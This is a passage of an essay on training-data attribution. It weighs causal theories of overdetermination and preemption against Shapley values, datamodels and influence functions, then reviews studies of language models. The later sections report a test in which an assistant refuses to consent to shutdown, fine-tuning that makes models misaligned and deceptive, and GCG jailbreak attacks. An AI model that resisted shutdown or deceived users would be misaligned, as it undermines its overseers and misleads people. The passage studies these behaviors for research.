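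Mutlu counted a pair as matched when both networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates of shared training. The matched pairs' internal representations still differed, by an average of 0.139 on a scale where zero means that the activations in two chosen layers have the same geometry. In a separate test with five pairs, the difference averaged 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates and had not faded.

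The difference also appeared when the early stages used upright and rotated digits instead of different digits. New classifiers trained on the two networks' activations performed almost equally well when given 500 labeled examples per digit, so the difference didn't mean that one network had lost information. In a further test, changing the networks' activation function reduced the difference in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

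The two networks in each pair had the same starting weights and later training, so the remaining difference between them must come from the early stages. That difference may not be specific to learning low digits first, since even a trivial early change might lead two networks to different representations. The experiments also used one small network design and one simple kind of data, so they don't show how long such traces last in a large language model.

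"Alike" here means similar overall accuracy. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3 percent of individual pictures, so averaging a behavior over many pictures can hide such differences. The experiment is also a problem for any attribution that treats training data as an unordered collection. Both networks in a pair learned from the same examples, so no list of those examples, however accurately weighted, could explain why the two differ. The explanation has to include the order of the examples, which is therefore a structuring cause as well.

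## What if no single training example made the difference?

Suppose that two documents in a model's training data give the date of an obscure battle, and that training on either one is enough for the model to answer a question about the date correctly. If we leave out one document and retrain, the model still gives the right date because it learned it from the other. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet a model trained without either wouldn't be able to give the date. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has several causes, each enough to produce it.

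*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), in its account of David Lewis's theory, describes overdetermination by causes as relatively rare and limited to a handful of events when it does happen, such as several assassins shooting one victim at once. Training data are probably different, because thousands of web pages may state the same popular fact. The test of removing one example and checking whether the model changes may therefore fail for much of what a language model has learned.

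### Two copies of one example

Call the documents *a* and *b*, and let the measured behavior be 1 if the model gives the right date and 0 if it doesn't. Retraining then gives 1 for any data set that contains *a*, *b* or both, and 0 for any other.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides this result among the examples. To calculate it, one adds the training examples one at a time, retrains after each addition and notes how much the response changes. An example's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. Example *a* raises the response from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before *b*, and adds nothing in the rest because *b* has already raised it. Its Shapley value is therefore ½, as is *b*'s. Deng and colleagues place Data Shapley, which applies this idea to training data, among the methods that average an example's contribution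 over subsets of the data.

A linear datamodel fitted on random halves of the data also gives each document ½, but calculates it differently. If the data set is large, a random half is about equally likely to contain both documents, only *a*, only *b*, or neither. The response averages 1 over the halves with *a* and ½ over the halves without it, so the coefficient of *a* is ½ (ignoring the penalty that shrinks coefficients in practice). The same holds for *b*. The average response over all halves is ¾, so the intercept is ¼. The datamodel therefore predicts ¼ for data with neither document, ¾ for data with one, and 1.25 for data with both, including the full data set. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, and a response of 1.25 is impossible.

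Each number still correctly answers a causal question. The leave-one-out effect of zero means that the document was unnecessary given the rest of the actual data. The datamodel's ½ means that, in general, including the document raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points when one trains on random halves of the data. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect, as Ilyas and colleagues note of a closely related estimate. The Shapley value is the document's share of the credit. No retraining would produce half a right answer, but the shares of all the documents always add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing.

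The two scores of ½ come apart when there are more copies:

| Copies | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each | Half-subset coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

In every row, removing all the copies lowers the response by 1. With ten copies, the coefficients add up to almost zero, because a random half of the data nearly always contains at least one of the ten. Ilyas and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested using smaller subsets. In one of their examples, a datamodel fitted on tenths of the data found a set of near-duplicates of the target picture that one fitted on halves had missed. But smaller subsets still don't give the right sum. With tenths, each of the ten copies would get a coefficient of about 0.39, for a total of 3.9 instead of 1.

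### Lightning, matches and documents

Lewis's 1973 theory starts from causal dependence, where an event *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. The right answer about the battle depends on neither document. Hitchcock (2007) says many authors take cases like this to show that a cause need not be necessary for its effect, but Lewis did not. He thought symmetric overdetermination was a poor test for any theory, because people have no clear judgments about it.

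The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl do give a verdict, in *Causes and Explanations*. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down. To test whether the first match is a cause, we suppose the second is unlit and ask whether the forest would still have burned without the first. It wouldn't, so the first match is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Roughly, we may change other facts only if the forest would still burn with the first match lit. For the documents, we remove *b* and compare a model trained with *a* to one trained without it. The response falls from 1 to 0 without *a*, so *a* is a cause.

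Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, narrowed the definition so that one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not change them. One therefore can't suppose that the second match is unlit, so the cause of the fire is the pair of matches, and each match is only part of a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably reverses the logic of the examples, since the matches count as a joint cause when either is enough and as two separate causes when the fire needs both. For training data the verdict seems less odd, because it matches what a developer would have to remove. To stop the response, the developer can remove either document if both are needed, but must remove both if either is enough.

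*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's measure of *responsibility* to a similar fire, with lightning in place of one match. In these cases responsibility is 1 divided by the number of events in the cause. Each event gets ½ if either is enough and 1 if the fire needs both. The ½ looks like the Shapley value, but the Shapley value doesn't change between the two cases:

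| | Either document is enough | The response needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Responsibility of each | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Half-subset coefficient of each | ½ | ½ |
| Datamodel's prediction for the full data | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Someone who knows only that a document has a Shapley value of ½ can't tell whether removing it would change the answer completely or not at all.

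Whether finding one document is enough depends partly on who is asking. Halpern and Pearl think that one of two matches reasonably explains a fire if either was enough to start it, but that a serious investigator would keep looking if the fire needed both. A user who wants to know where a model got a date may likewise be satisfied with one of two sufficient documents, but a developer who wants to remove the date from the model has to find both.

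Whether a training example counts as a cause also depends on how the effect is described. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain in April had not delayed the fire until June. On their definition, the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire at all. Similarly, a second copy of a document might raise the probability of the right date from 0.90 to 0.95. The copy would then be a cause of the extra confidence, but not of that date being the model's most likely answer. Measuring the log-probability can therefore reveal small effects that would be missed by checking only whether the answer changes.

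### When one example gets there first

In overdetermination both causes produce the effect, whereas in *preemption* only one does, and the other would have produced it if the first hadn't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, assassins A and B both take aim at a dictator. A fires, and B sees this and doesn't fire. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would have fired instead, but A is plainly a cause of it and B is not.

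Training can work this way too. Suppose we train the model y = θx from θ = 0, with a step size of 1, on two copies of the point (1, 1), first *a* and then *b*. The step on *a* moves θ to 1. The model now fits the point perfectly, so the slope of the loss on *b* is zero and the step on *b* changes nothing. The trained model predicts 1 at x = 1, and removing either copy alone would not change that prediction. If the two copies had been in the same batch, each would have supplied half of the step, which would have been symmetric overdetermination.

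Neither retraining on altered data nor the derivatives that MAGIC computes can distinguish these histories. In the sequential run, the derivatives are zero for both copies because the step on *b* makes up for any weakening of the step on *a*. TracIn can distinguish the histories because it credits examples with the changes at their own steps. It gives *a* 1 and *b* 0 in the sequential run, and ½ each when they share a batch.

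Lewis handled the assassins by looking for a chain of dependence. The bullet in midair depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then B has already decided not to fire. In the training run, the obvious chain is incomplete. The weight just after the first step depends on *a*, but the final prediction doesn't depend on that weight, because *b* comes later and would correct it. This is closer to an example that Halpern and Pearl discuss, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have hit it. They conclude that a causal model can distinguish Suzy's contribution from Billy's only if it includes a variable that differs according to whose rock shattered the bottle, such as whether Billy's rock hit the intact bottle.

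In a training run, the size of each update can serve as that variable. Halpern's modified definition lets us hold the update from *b* at its actual value of zero while we remove *a*. The prediction then falls to 0, so *a* is a cause. Holding other updates at their actual values does not make *b* a cause in the same way. With a complete record of the run, we could carry out this test by removing an example and replaying the other examples' recorded updates instead of computing new ones. If the response is linear in the weights, the replay lowers it by exactly the removed example's TracIn credit. This gives TracIn a counterfactual meaning that it seemed to lack when compared with retraining. However, the counterfactual is artificial, because the replayed updates were computed for weights that the altered model no longer has.

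### How large a group?

If removing single examples rarely makes a difference, researchers can remove groups instead. Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make networks misclassify a given CIFAR-10 picture on average. They couldn't try every set, so they removed the pictures with the largest datamodel coefficients, retrained after removing 10, 20, 40 and so on, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They increased that number by a fifth to be safe, then retrained to check that removing that many pictures caused the misclassification. It did for more than 90 percent of the 300 test pictures they tried.

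For a fifth of the target pictures, removing fewer than 40 training pictures was enough to change the model's response. For more than a quarter, it took fewer than 100, and for half, about 200 to 250. These are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. With the best of the other attribution methods tested, changing the response for a fifth of the targets would have required removing over 600 training pictures per target, instead of fewer than 40. So when removing a group of training examples doesn't change a response, it may only mean that the wrong group was removed.

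The same experiments are the best evidence that contributions can add up. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the effect of removing a group of images by summing the images' coefficients. They tested groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the effects of actual retraining on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. They had little explanation for why a linear function worked so well. Pooling groups of such different sizes probably raises the correlations, because larger groups tend to have larger effects. The experiments also measured a graded margin averaged over many networks, which makes abrupt jumps like those in the two-document case less likely.

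Influence functions estimate the effect of single examples and are less accurate for groups. In the three-point model with (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6), the influence estimate is +0.67 for removing one copy of (1, 1) and twice that, +1.33, for removing both. Retraining without both raises the prediction by 2, from 7 to 9. Even the exact leave-one-out effects, +0.8 each, add up to only 1.6, because when one copy is removed, the other still holds the prediction down.

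Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, criticize summing scores because it ignores interactions and counts near-duplicates more than once. They propose scoring a whole group by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it. A version that takes less computation builds the group one example at a time, always adding the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a prediction has a variance of 1 before training and each observation has a noise variance of 0.1. An exact copy of the target lowers the prediction's variance by 0.91, to 0.09, and a second copy lowers it by only another 0.04. This limits double counting. However, given the network's gradients, the score doesn't depend on the training examples' labels, so it can show which examples made the prediction more certain, but not why the model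 gave one date rather than another.

### Patterns instead of examples

Dretske's account may not need single examples. His rat learns over many trials, and nobody would expect one of them to be the structuring cause of its pressing the lever. If the rat has 100 rewarded trials and the habit forms only with at least 60, every trial has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing any 41 prevents the habit. On Halpern's modified definition, each set of 41 is then a joint cause, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sets. A list of them would be useless as an explanation. A much better explanation is that pressing the lever in the light brought food often enough.

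On this view the structuring cause is a fact about the data as a whole, for instance that closing brackets follow open ones. This fits Dretske's account well, since a regularity that no single trial contains explains the link between C and M. It may also fit mechanisms such as induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, which seem to form from the data as a whole. The fact that brackets matched can make a difference even if no single file did. One could object that only particular examples change the weights, not regularities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it seems possible to state Lewis's definition of dependence for facts instead of events.

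The danger is that the claim becomes too easy to make. Removing all the data would stop any response, and removing all computer code would take away indentation, keywords and much else along with the matching brackets. A test has to change the pattern and as little else as possible. One could retrain on three versions of the data:

- **Different examples, same pattern.** Replace the code files with other files of the same kind in which brackets match. If the pattern is the cause, the model should still close its brackets.
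- **Same examples, broken pattern.** Keep the files, but move their closing brackets to random places. The brackets are as frequent as before, so if the model stops closing them at the right points, their frequency alone can't have been what mattered.
- **Same examples, other damage.** Move an equal number of some other symbol, to check that disorder in general doesn't have the same effect.

Breaking the pattern in a tenth, half or all of the files would show how much of it the model needs. Each version needs several training runs. Adding up influence scores is a poor substitute, because first-order estimates are least reliable when many examples change at once, as they do here.

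Overdetermination can also occur at this level. If the model still closes its brackets after training on the scrambled code, the pattern in the code may have been irrelevant, or the matched brackets in mathematical text may have been enough for the model to learn the behavior. One would have to scramble both kinds of text to find out which.

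## What have these methods shown about the conduct of language models?

Researchers usually score training documents one at a time and then look for a pattern among those with the highest scores. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 when they applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. Those models are small by current standards, but later studies have faced the same difficulties.

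### A refusal to be shut down

In one of their test cases, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and replies that it enjoys living and learning. The researchers searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each for those that most raised the estimated probability of this reply.

For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words with the reply but not its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew can't stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes the study, also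 reports that the team translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the top ten English sequences influenced the translated reply. The sequences had considerably more influence in the larger models, so shared English words can't be the whole explanation.

Grosse and colleagues thought these results supported the view that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training text. They found no influential sequences about complex plans, which they would have expected if the reply came from planning for survival. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan could come from many texts, none of which would score highly.

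An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10 percent, were rare, and the researchers inferred that such replies depend on many sequences together. Still, in the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. A high score also didn't guarantee a meaningful connection. When the assistant gave a plan for making paperclips, a highly influential sequence for the smallest model, with a score of 0.910, was just the word "paper" repeated.

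As well as ranking documents, the team wrote artificial ones and scored them. They invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and asked the model to complete a sentence with his name. Training sentences that described the office before giving the name had a high influence. When the name came first, the influence was lower, and deleting the description of the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. This suggests that the order of the two phrases matters as well as the fact they state, but the researchers warn that a full training run might generalize across orders in ways that influence functions miss.

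They did not check any of these attributions by retraining. The four models they analyzed were also only pre-trained, whereas the assistant that refused to be shut down was fine-tuned and larger than any of them. By their own account, the results therefore concern how a model becomes able to give such a reply before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave this reply rather than another.

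The study supports only the narrow claim that one more copy of the Hal passage in the training data would make the 52-billion-parameter model slightly more likely to refuse. Finding out whether a model trained on no such fiction would have consented would require removing the whole theme from the data.

Other researchers doubt that the method works well on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that it performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and fine-tuning that may not have converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

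### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect the answer

Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pre-training data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used their method, TrackStar, to search all the pre-training data of a model with 8 billion weights. The data consisted of 365 million passages of web text (160 billion tokens), which the model went through twice in training. The researchers stored each passage's gradient as a compressed list of 65,536 numbers and reused it for every question. These lists took up 87 terabytes.

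Researchers compared TrackStar, a training-data attribution method, with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning. They used 5,415 facts, each written as a sentence for a language model to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each fact, they asked which passages state it and which affect the model's answer. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

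| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages changed the probability of the answer more than twice as much as a step on the passages from keyword search. In a separate test with Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

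The passages that TrackStar found help to explain the difference. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have little information about Shumye and predict Addis Ababa from his name. The top passage for a Dutch writer's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer without stating it. Other passages repeat an answer, which seems to make it more likely in general. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

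The same search can help explain wrong answers. Of 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5 percent were supported by at least one of the top ten passages, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but there is a Victoria Park in London. Much more often, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

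A passage that supports a model's answer did not necessarily produce it. The passages that support an answer and those that influenced it overlap more in larger models and with more training. For the most common facts, though, the search found fewer supporting passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned these facts so early that their gradients had almost vanished by the end of training. If so, a low score would be weak evidence that a passage did not matter during training.

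They did not check the attributions by retraining, which they considered intractable for pre-training at this scale. Instead, they trained the finished model for one extra step. TrackStar's score estimates something close to the effect of such a step, so the test favors TrackStar over keyword search (BM25). The test supports the claim that further training on TrackStar's passages makes the finished model more disposed to answer correctly than no further training or training on BM25's passages. Whether the model would have lacked the answer if it had never been trained on TrackStar's passages remains open.

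The study also shows that a method can fail badly when researchers apply it to more data. The team's version of TRAK scored 0.401 when ranking about 300 candidate sentences, on a scale where 1 means that a supporting sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

### Removing examples and training again

Retraining is feasible for fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pre-training. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on several practical tasks, some of which involved removing the top-ranked examples and retraining.

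Their results for factual questions agree with TrackStar's. They fine-tuned models on 6,708 examples, some of which stated the facts in question. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 ranked 86.6 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, whereas LESS, which compares gradients, ranked only 3.6 percent there. But after retraining without BM25's top ten examples, the model still answered correctly 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 29.3 percent without LESS's top ten. Removing LESS's choices therefore lowered accuracy more, although few of them stated the fact.

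A model may already know real facts from pre-training, so the team also taught models false ones. They chose 20 pairs of answers and, in half of the training examples with the first answer, replaced it with the second. In one pair, Italy became Canada. The fine-tuned model then completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", although no training example had said so. For each altered answer, the team removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, retrained, and counted how often the false answers remained:

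| Method that chose the removed examples | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

The result for gradient similarity on the largest model is striking because most of the altered examples, which averaged about 60 per pair, remained in the data after the removal. True and altered examples were equally common at first, so removing a few altered ones may have been enough to tip the balance toward the true ones.

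The table may overstate the effect of the removals, because the team tested only questions to which the original model had given the false answer five times out of five. Some of those answers might have changed after any retraining, even on the same data, and the published results include no run with ten random examples removed. The comparison between methods avoids this problem, and it supports the claim that the examples chosen by gradient similarity contributed more to the 8-billion-weight model's tendency to answer falsely than the examples chosen by BM25 did.

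The team ran a similar test on safety. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned three models. For each method, they then removed the 30 conversations it ranked as most likely to be unsafe and retrained. Removing LESS's choices reduced the rate of seriously unsafe answers in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three sets of unsafe conversations. The largest reduction was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 40.7 to 22.7 percent. Removing the choices of WildGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, reduced the rate in only five comparisons, although WildGuard was better at identifying the unsafe conversations. The researchers averaged over repeated answers but apparently not over repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

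Attribution was less reliable when the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests. These resemble unsafe conversations in subject and style, and the attribution methods often confused the two. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LESS's accuracy with the largest model dropped from 0.627 to 0.372, while WildGuard's hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues retrained models only for the version without refusals, so their results don't show what a developer would lose by removing refusals by mistake.

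### Bad advice with wider effects

In these experiments, the behavior closely resembled the training examples behind it, but the connection can be much less obvious. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient*. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code that users hadn't requested went on to give malicious advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to programming. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching.

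These comparisons are already retraining counterfactuals. They show that the insecure code made the models more likely to behave badly than secure code would have, and that the effect depended on the context in which the code appeared. Because they compare whole data sets, they don't show which examples were responsible.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on three sets of about 6,000 examples of bad advice, on cars, careers and education. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning, they asked it 44 questions ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers graded below 3 as misaligned. More than 95 percent of the answers were aligned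 before fine-tuning, but about 45 percent were misaligned after fine-tuning on the career advice.

The team scored the training examples by first computing the gradient of the model's own answers, with opposite signs for answers the grader rated above and below average for the same question. This removed features that all the answers shared, such as being in English. They then compared the result with each training example's gradient, using either EK-FAC or simple gradient similarity. For each filter, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained 12 times with different starting weights and data orders.

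| Career advice used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All of it | about 45% |
| Without a random fifth | about 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Without the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| Without the fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Here retraining confirms the attribution, because fine-tuning OLMo on the most influential fifth of the data made it more likely to give misaligned answers than fine-tuning it on a random fifth did. Each figure summarizes 12 runs, so this is a general claim about fine-tuning OLMo on this data.

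More surprisingly, removing the least influential fifth of the examples increased misalignment, even though the model saw less bad advice. Some of the removed examples were close to sensible. One told a business analyst who wanted to move into sales to read about negotiation and practice sales pitches with friends. One of the most influential examples, by contrast, advised explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The milder advice may have diluted the effect of the rest, but training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model.

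The data were also redundant. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing, and training on a random 5 percent, or about 295 examples, produced roughly the full effect. The rate ranged from 20 percent with a badly chosen 5 percent of the data to 60 percent with a well-chosen one. Many different small sets were enough to make the model misaligned, and no single example was necessary.

The team also divided the ranking into tenths and trained on each separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends.

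The scores may have partly measured how strongly an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of examples also gave bad advice less often within the original subject, just under 80 percent of the time instead of about 95.

Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for why some examples were more influential. They had a language model rate each example for features such as wrongness, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and choosing data by these features changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. So the attribution identifies a set of structuring causes but not the property that made them effective.

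### The same advice in different models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the work with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. Bad advice made every model misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of the examples always led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. However, which examples were most influential differed between models. For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, it was sometimes negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

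The models' scores could differ only because the estimates are noisy, so the team also filtered one model's data using another model's scores and retrained it. This usually worked, but less well than using the model's own scores. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly work better than scores from models in other families.

An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, and these models had very different weights before they saw any bad advice. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already learned to represent. If this is right, the structuring cause includes both the bad advice and the pre-training data that gave the model this persona. Concept Influence, a related method, scores examples by their connection with such internal representations.

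### From insecure code to harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues looked for a trace of emergent misalignment in the gradients of the original code examples. They used two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and the other on the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that were clearly misaligned. Then they measured how similar the gradients of these answers were to those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

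The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Model that computed the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

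In the fine-tuned Mistral model, insecure code is clearly related to harmful answers. In Qwen the relation is weak, and with Mistral's answers it reverses, so secure code usually scores higher than insecure code.

The researchers did not check this result by retraining. They already knew from the earlier comparison with secure code that insecure code causes emergent misalignment. The gradients could add a ranking of the insecure examples, but nobody has tested whether removing the highest-scoring ones would make the models less misaligned.

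The AUC is also hard to read as evidence of history because the relation appears only in models that have already become misaligned, and these models had been trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. The gradients for the two sets may differ simply because the models had seen one and not the other. Testing insecure code that the models had never seen would help to rule this out. As it stands, the result supports a claim about the finished Mistral model, namely that a small further training step on insecure code would tend to favor its harmful answers more than a step on secure code would.

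The same paper also describes a separate experiment that the team did check by retraining. They took Tulu 3, a fine-tuning data set of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of known unsafe answers. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight processors, because they used only the last four blocks of layers in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then fine-tuned three larger models on the remaining data, three times each, and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

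| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all data | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing the fifth of the data selected by gradients left these models less disposed to comply under attack than training on all the data, filtering for harmful content, or removing a random fifth. The selected examples had therefore made the models more disposed to comply. Most of them would look harmless to a reader, and some were refusals, so filters that judge content can't be expected to catch such data. Subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, is an extreme case.

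Removing more data did not always help. For Llama, the rate fell to 30 percent when the team removed a fifth of the data but rose to 39 percent when they removed two fifths, probably because they had started removing examples that made the model safer. They also noticed that the removed mathematics examples more often contained error messages from failed code, but they present this only as a correlation. One could test whether the link is causal by removing just those examples and training again.

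One small model's scores worked for three other models here, whereas the bad-advice scores depended heavily on the model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct, and therefore more specific to a particular model, than the link between ordinary training data and general safety.

### What nobody can check yet

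All the retraining checks described here concern fine-tuning. The main obstacle to doing them for pre-training is the computation required. A linear datamodeling score usually takes 500 training runs, each on half the data. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues studied, that would take as much computation as pre-training the model 250 times.

A developer could run the check on a smaller model instead, but the results might not carry over. The most influential sequences for the shutdown conversation were entirely different in the smallest and largest models, and the influence of bad advice varied between models of the same family. Another option that takes less compute is to save a checkpoint late in pre-training and repeat only the remainder without certain documents. This would test only what those documents contributed after the checkpoint.

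Outsiders face a more basic problem, because most developers don't publish their training data. The developers of OLMo do, but those of Llama and DeepSeek publish only the weights. Anyone can use the weights to score public web pages, but the scores don't show which pages the model learned from. For models that companies offer only through a chat service, outsiders have neither the weights nor the data, so they can't compute gradients.

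Secrecy about pre-training also limits what outsiders can learn from their own fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues had complete control over the bad advice and could repeat the fine-tuning as often as they could afford. But when Qwen and Llama responded to different examples, the reason may have been in pre-training data that only their developers have seen. Researchers can at least search OLMo's pre-training data for texts that might have prepared the model to learn from certain advice, even if they can't afford to pre-train it again without those texts.

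## What changes when the model's own behavior produces its training data?

When researchers remove a document from a pre-training corpus and train again, the other documents stay the same. An animal that learns from reward has no fixed corpus. When Dretske's rat first got food for pressing the lever, the reward slightly strengthened the link between the light and the pressing. The stronger link led to more presses, each of which could bring food and strengthen the link again. If the first press had changed nothing in the rat, its later experiences would have been different too.

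Reinforcement learning is the nearest counterpart in AI. The learner receives an input, produces an action and gets a numerical reward. It then adjusts its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action for each input. For a language model, the input is a prompt, the action is a response, and the reward is often a score from another network.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's conditions for agency miss what is special about systems whose behavior produces their training data. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets the conditions because an internal state correlated with red pellets gains control of its pecking, partly because of that correlation. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned from labeled pictures, also meets them, because a pattern of activity correlated with pandas came to produce the label "panda". But AlexNet has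 no influence over the pictures it receives next. A reinforcement learner can learn an action that earns no immediate reward because the action leads to situations where rewards are available, and Butlin thinks this makes it an agent. The important consequence for attribution is that a reinforcement learner's training data depend on the learner itself.

### Replay and intervention

An early experience can therefore affect the finished model in two ways. It changes the weights, and later updates carry that change forward. It also changes which experiences the learner has later. Attribution methods for a fixed dataset capture only the first. Even unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every later training step, keeps the data used in those steps fixed.

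Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two counterfactuals. Both keep the actual run up to and including a given experience, then change the weight of that experience's update from 1 to 1 + ε. With ε = −1, the learner has the experience but doesn't learn from it.

- *Replay* holds the later data fixed. The altered learner goes through the same experiences that the original learner had.
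- *Intervention* lets the altered learner collect its own later data. The result is an average over the futures that could follow.

If later data don't depend on the learner, as in ordinary pre-training, the two agree on average.

### A bandit in which the two disagree

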